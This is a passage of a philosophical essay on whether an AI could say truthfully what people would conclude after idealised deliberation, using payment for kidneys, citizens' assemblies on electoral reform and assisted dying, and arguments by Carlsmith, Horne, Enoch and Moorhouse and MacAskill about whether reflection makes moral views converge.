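| Lewis | True | True if the freak case is too unlike our world to count, otherwise false | False |
| Hájek | True | False | False |

"They would probably have approved" is true in every column, and all three philosophers could accept it. Hájek's argument therefore does not undermine the claims of an AI that reports probabilities. But the probability depends on when the imagined debate begins. Approval may have been more likely in early 1983 than a year later, after Barry Jacobs's plan to broker kidneys had caused outrage.

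Some philosophers would count a plain "would" statement as true whenever its probability is high enough. That is convenient for a single verdict, but the risk of error grows with the number of verdicts. If an AI predicts 20 independent verdicts and each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only 36%. In another reply to Hájek, the philosopher Karen Lewis says that ordinary conversation ignores remote possibilities such as the escaping air. That seems right about breathing, but a 40% chance that Americans would have rejected payment is not remote.

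### Choosing the deliberation

There are also many ways to arrange a deliberation with full information, ample time and fair discussion. Stalnaker's test extends naturally to these. What people would have concluded is determinate if every reasonable way of running the deliberation leads to the same answer, and open otherwise.

It is hard to decide which ways of deliberating are reasonable. The participants could meet patients on dialysis before or after they meet poor people who have sold a kidney. They could decide by majority or continue until they all agree. They could be encouraged to imagine the suffering on both sides vividly, or to stay detached.

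Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that we can't choose how people should deliberate without relying on values. No fact about the world shows that vivid imagination is better than detachment. We could follow the participants' present views about how to deliberate, but those views may conflict or be mistaken. We could instead ask which procedure they would choose after deliberating well, but that is circular, like using the best voting system to decide which voting system is best. It also isn't enough that people endorse a procedure after going through it, because successful brainwashing would pass that test too.

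The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubt that even one person could reach a fully informed point of view. Sobel argues that to compare two lives properly, someone would need to know from the inside what each is like, and some experiences exclude others. Nobody can remember selling a kidney out of desperation and also know firsthand what it is like never to have been poor. Rosati adds that so much information would change the person, and who ended up judging would depend on how they changed.

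Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, illustrates the problem using the example of an environmentalist called Greenie. One ideal version of her is a peaceful conservationist and another is an eco-terrorist. Each would be appalled by the other, although both developed from the same present values.

David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that people's attitudes determine what is good should idealise those attitudes. We check that a watch has a good battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and we would have no such reason to check the battery. Similarly, if people's approval is what makes payment for kidneys acceptable, it is unclear why their present opinion needs improving. This objection concerns the authority of an idealised verdict, so even if Enoch is right, there could still be a fact about what the verdict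 would have been.

One reply to Enoch is that people can be wrong about what they are choosing even if no independent moral truth exists. In an example from Bernard Williams, someone wants to drink a glass of petrol, thinking it is gin. Correcting the mistake serves what the person already wants. This is a good reason to give people accurate information about kidney sales, but a weaker reason to make them more empathetic or give them a million years to think. Dale Dorsey goes further and argues that the view Enoch attacks requires idealised attitudes, though not in the way most of its defenders suppose.

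Carlsmith partly answers his own worries by suggesting that different procedures may still agree on a good deal. He doubts, for example, that many of his possible ideal selves would devote their resources to eating bricks. Horne answers that the actual person is free to choose which ideal self to follow. Applied to a society, Horne's answer would make the AI an adviser. It could report that vivid testimony from patients leads most groups to approve of payment while testimony from sellers leads most to reject it, and let the public decide which procedure to trust. Even this advice could influence the verdict, as self-fulfilling forecasts do.

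### Putting the same question to several assemblies

Real deliberations are much shorter than the imagined ones, but a few separate groups have deliberated on the same question. Their members hear from experts and argue with one another, unlike participants in multiple-worlds experiments.

In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia asked 160 randomly selected residents to spend most of a year considering how the province should elect its legislature. Ontario followed with a similar assembly of 103 people in 2006. Both recommended replacing the existing system with a more proportional one, by 146 votes to 7 in British Columbia and 94 to 8 in Ontario. But British Columbia's assembly chose a system in which voters rank candidates, while Ontario's chose one in which they vote for both a local candidate and a party. The preference for a more proportional system therefore looks fairly robust,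 but the choice of which one does not. Even the agreement on proportionality is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ontario's members knew what British Columbia's had decided.

Assisted dying is closer to the moral questions that an AI might face. Citizens' panels supported legalising it in Jersey in 2021 (78% of members), France in 2023 (76%) and England in 2024 (20 of 28 members, or 71%). Polls in all three places had already found majorities in favour, so the panels may have reached similar results because they started with similar opinions. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about whether panels would agree on questions where the public is divided or has no opinion yet.

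The result can also depend on who deliberates with whom. In a 2005 experiment in Colorado, Reid Hastie, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein had separate small groups of liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs discuss civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberal groups became more favourable and the conservative groups more opposed. Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and colleagues later examined 21 *deliberative polls*, in which organisers mix participants at random and give them balanced briefing materials. They found no strong or routine tendency for groups to become more extreme. Most people would probably consider the mixed groups fairer, which is itself a judgment about how people ought to deliberate.

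### Whether longer reflection brings agreement

An AI could imagine a deliberation lasting millions of years, but in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that so much reflection would probably not make people's moral views converge. Two people who start at the same spot are still close together after each walks ten metres, but they could be far apart after 100 miles. Similarly, people may agree now partly because they have reflected so little.

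They also think present agreement is shallower than it looks. Almost everyone values health and wealth, but these are useful for nearly any goal. People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the federal government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. The worldwide spread of liberal values could similarly be due to a single wave of change that might not have happened, or to economic conditions that advanced AI would end.

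Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that AI could resolve many factual disagreements and correct many errors of reasoning, and that much moral disagreement may rest on these. But people who agree on all the facts can still weigh their values differently. Even two people who want only to maximise happiness might disagree about which experiences are happiest.

This is a strong argument against expecting people to agree on an ideal future, which is Moorhouse and MacAskill's main concern. It is weaker against agreement on a single new option, because people with very different moral views can all approve of it. Suppose each person's view of the option is a number, where positive means approval, and everyone starts out undecided at zero. Each step of reflection changes that number by a random amount with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1.

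| Steps of reflection | Average position | Standard deviation between people | Share who approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 84% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | Nearly everyone |

People end up ten times as far apart, yet they agree more about the verdict. Without the shared push towards approval, they would spread out just as far but stay evenly divided. The main question is therefore whether reflection pushes most people the same way on the option. An argument advantage might provide such a push, but researchers have tested that idea against only a few decades of ordinary debate.

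Even if reflection produced agreement, people might not act on it. Forethought's essay suggests that many would see their idealised selves as alien and ignore their advice. Something similar happened in Ontario, where 63% of voters rejected the assembly's proposal in a 2007 referendum. An AI could therefore be right that people would approve of an option after ideal deliberation, even if they never actually approve of it.
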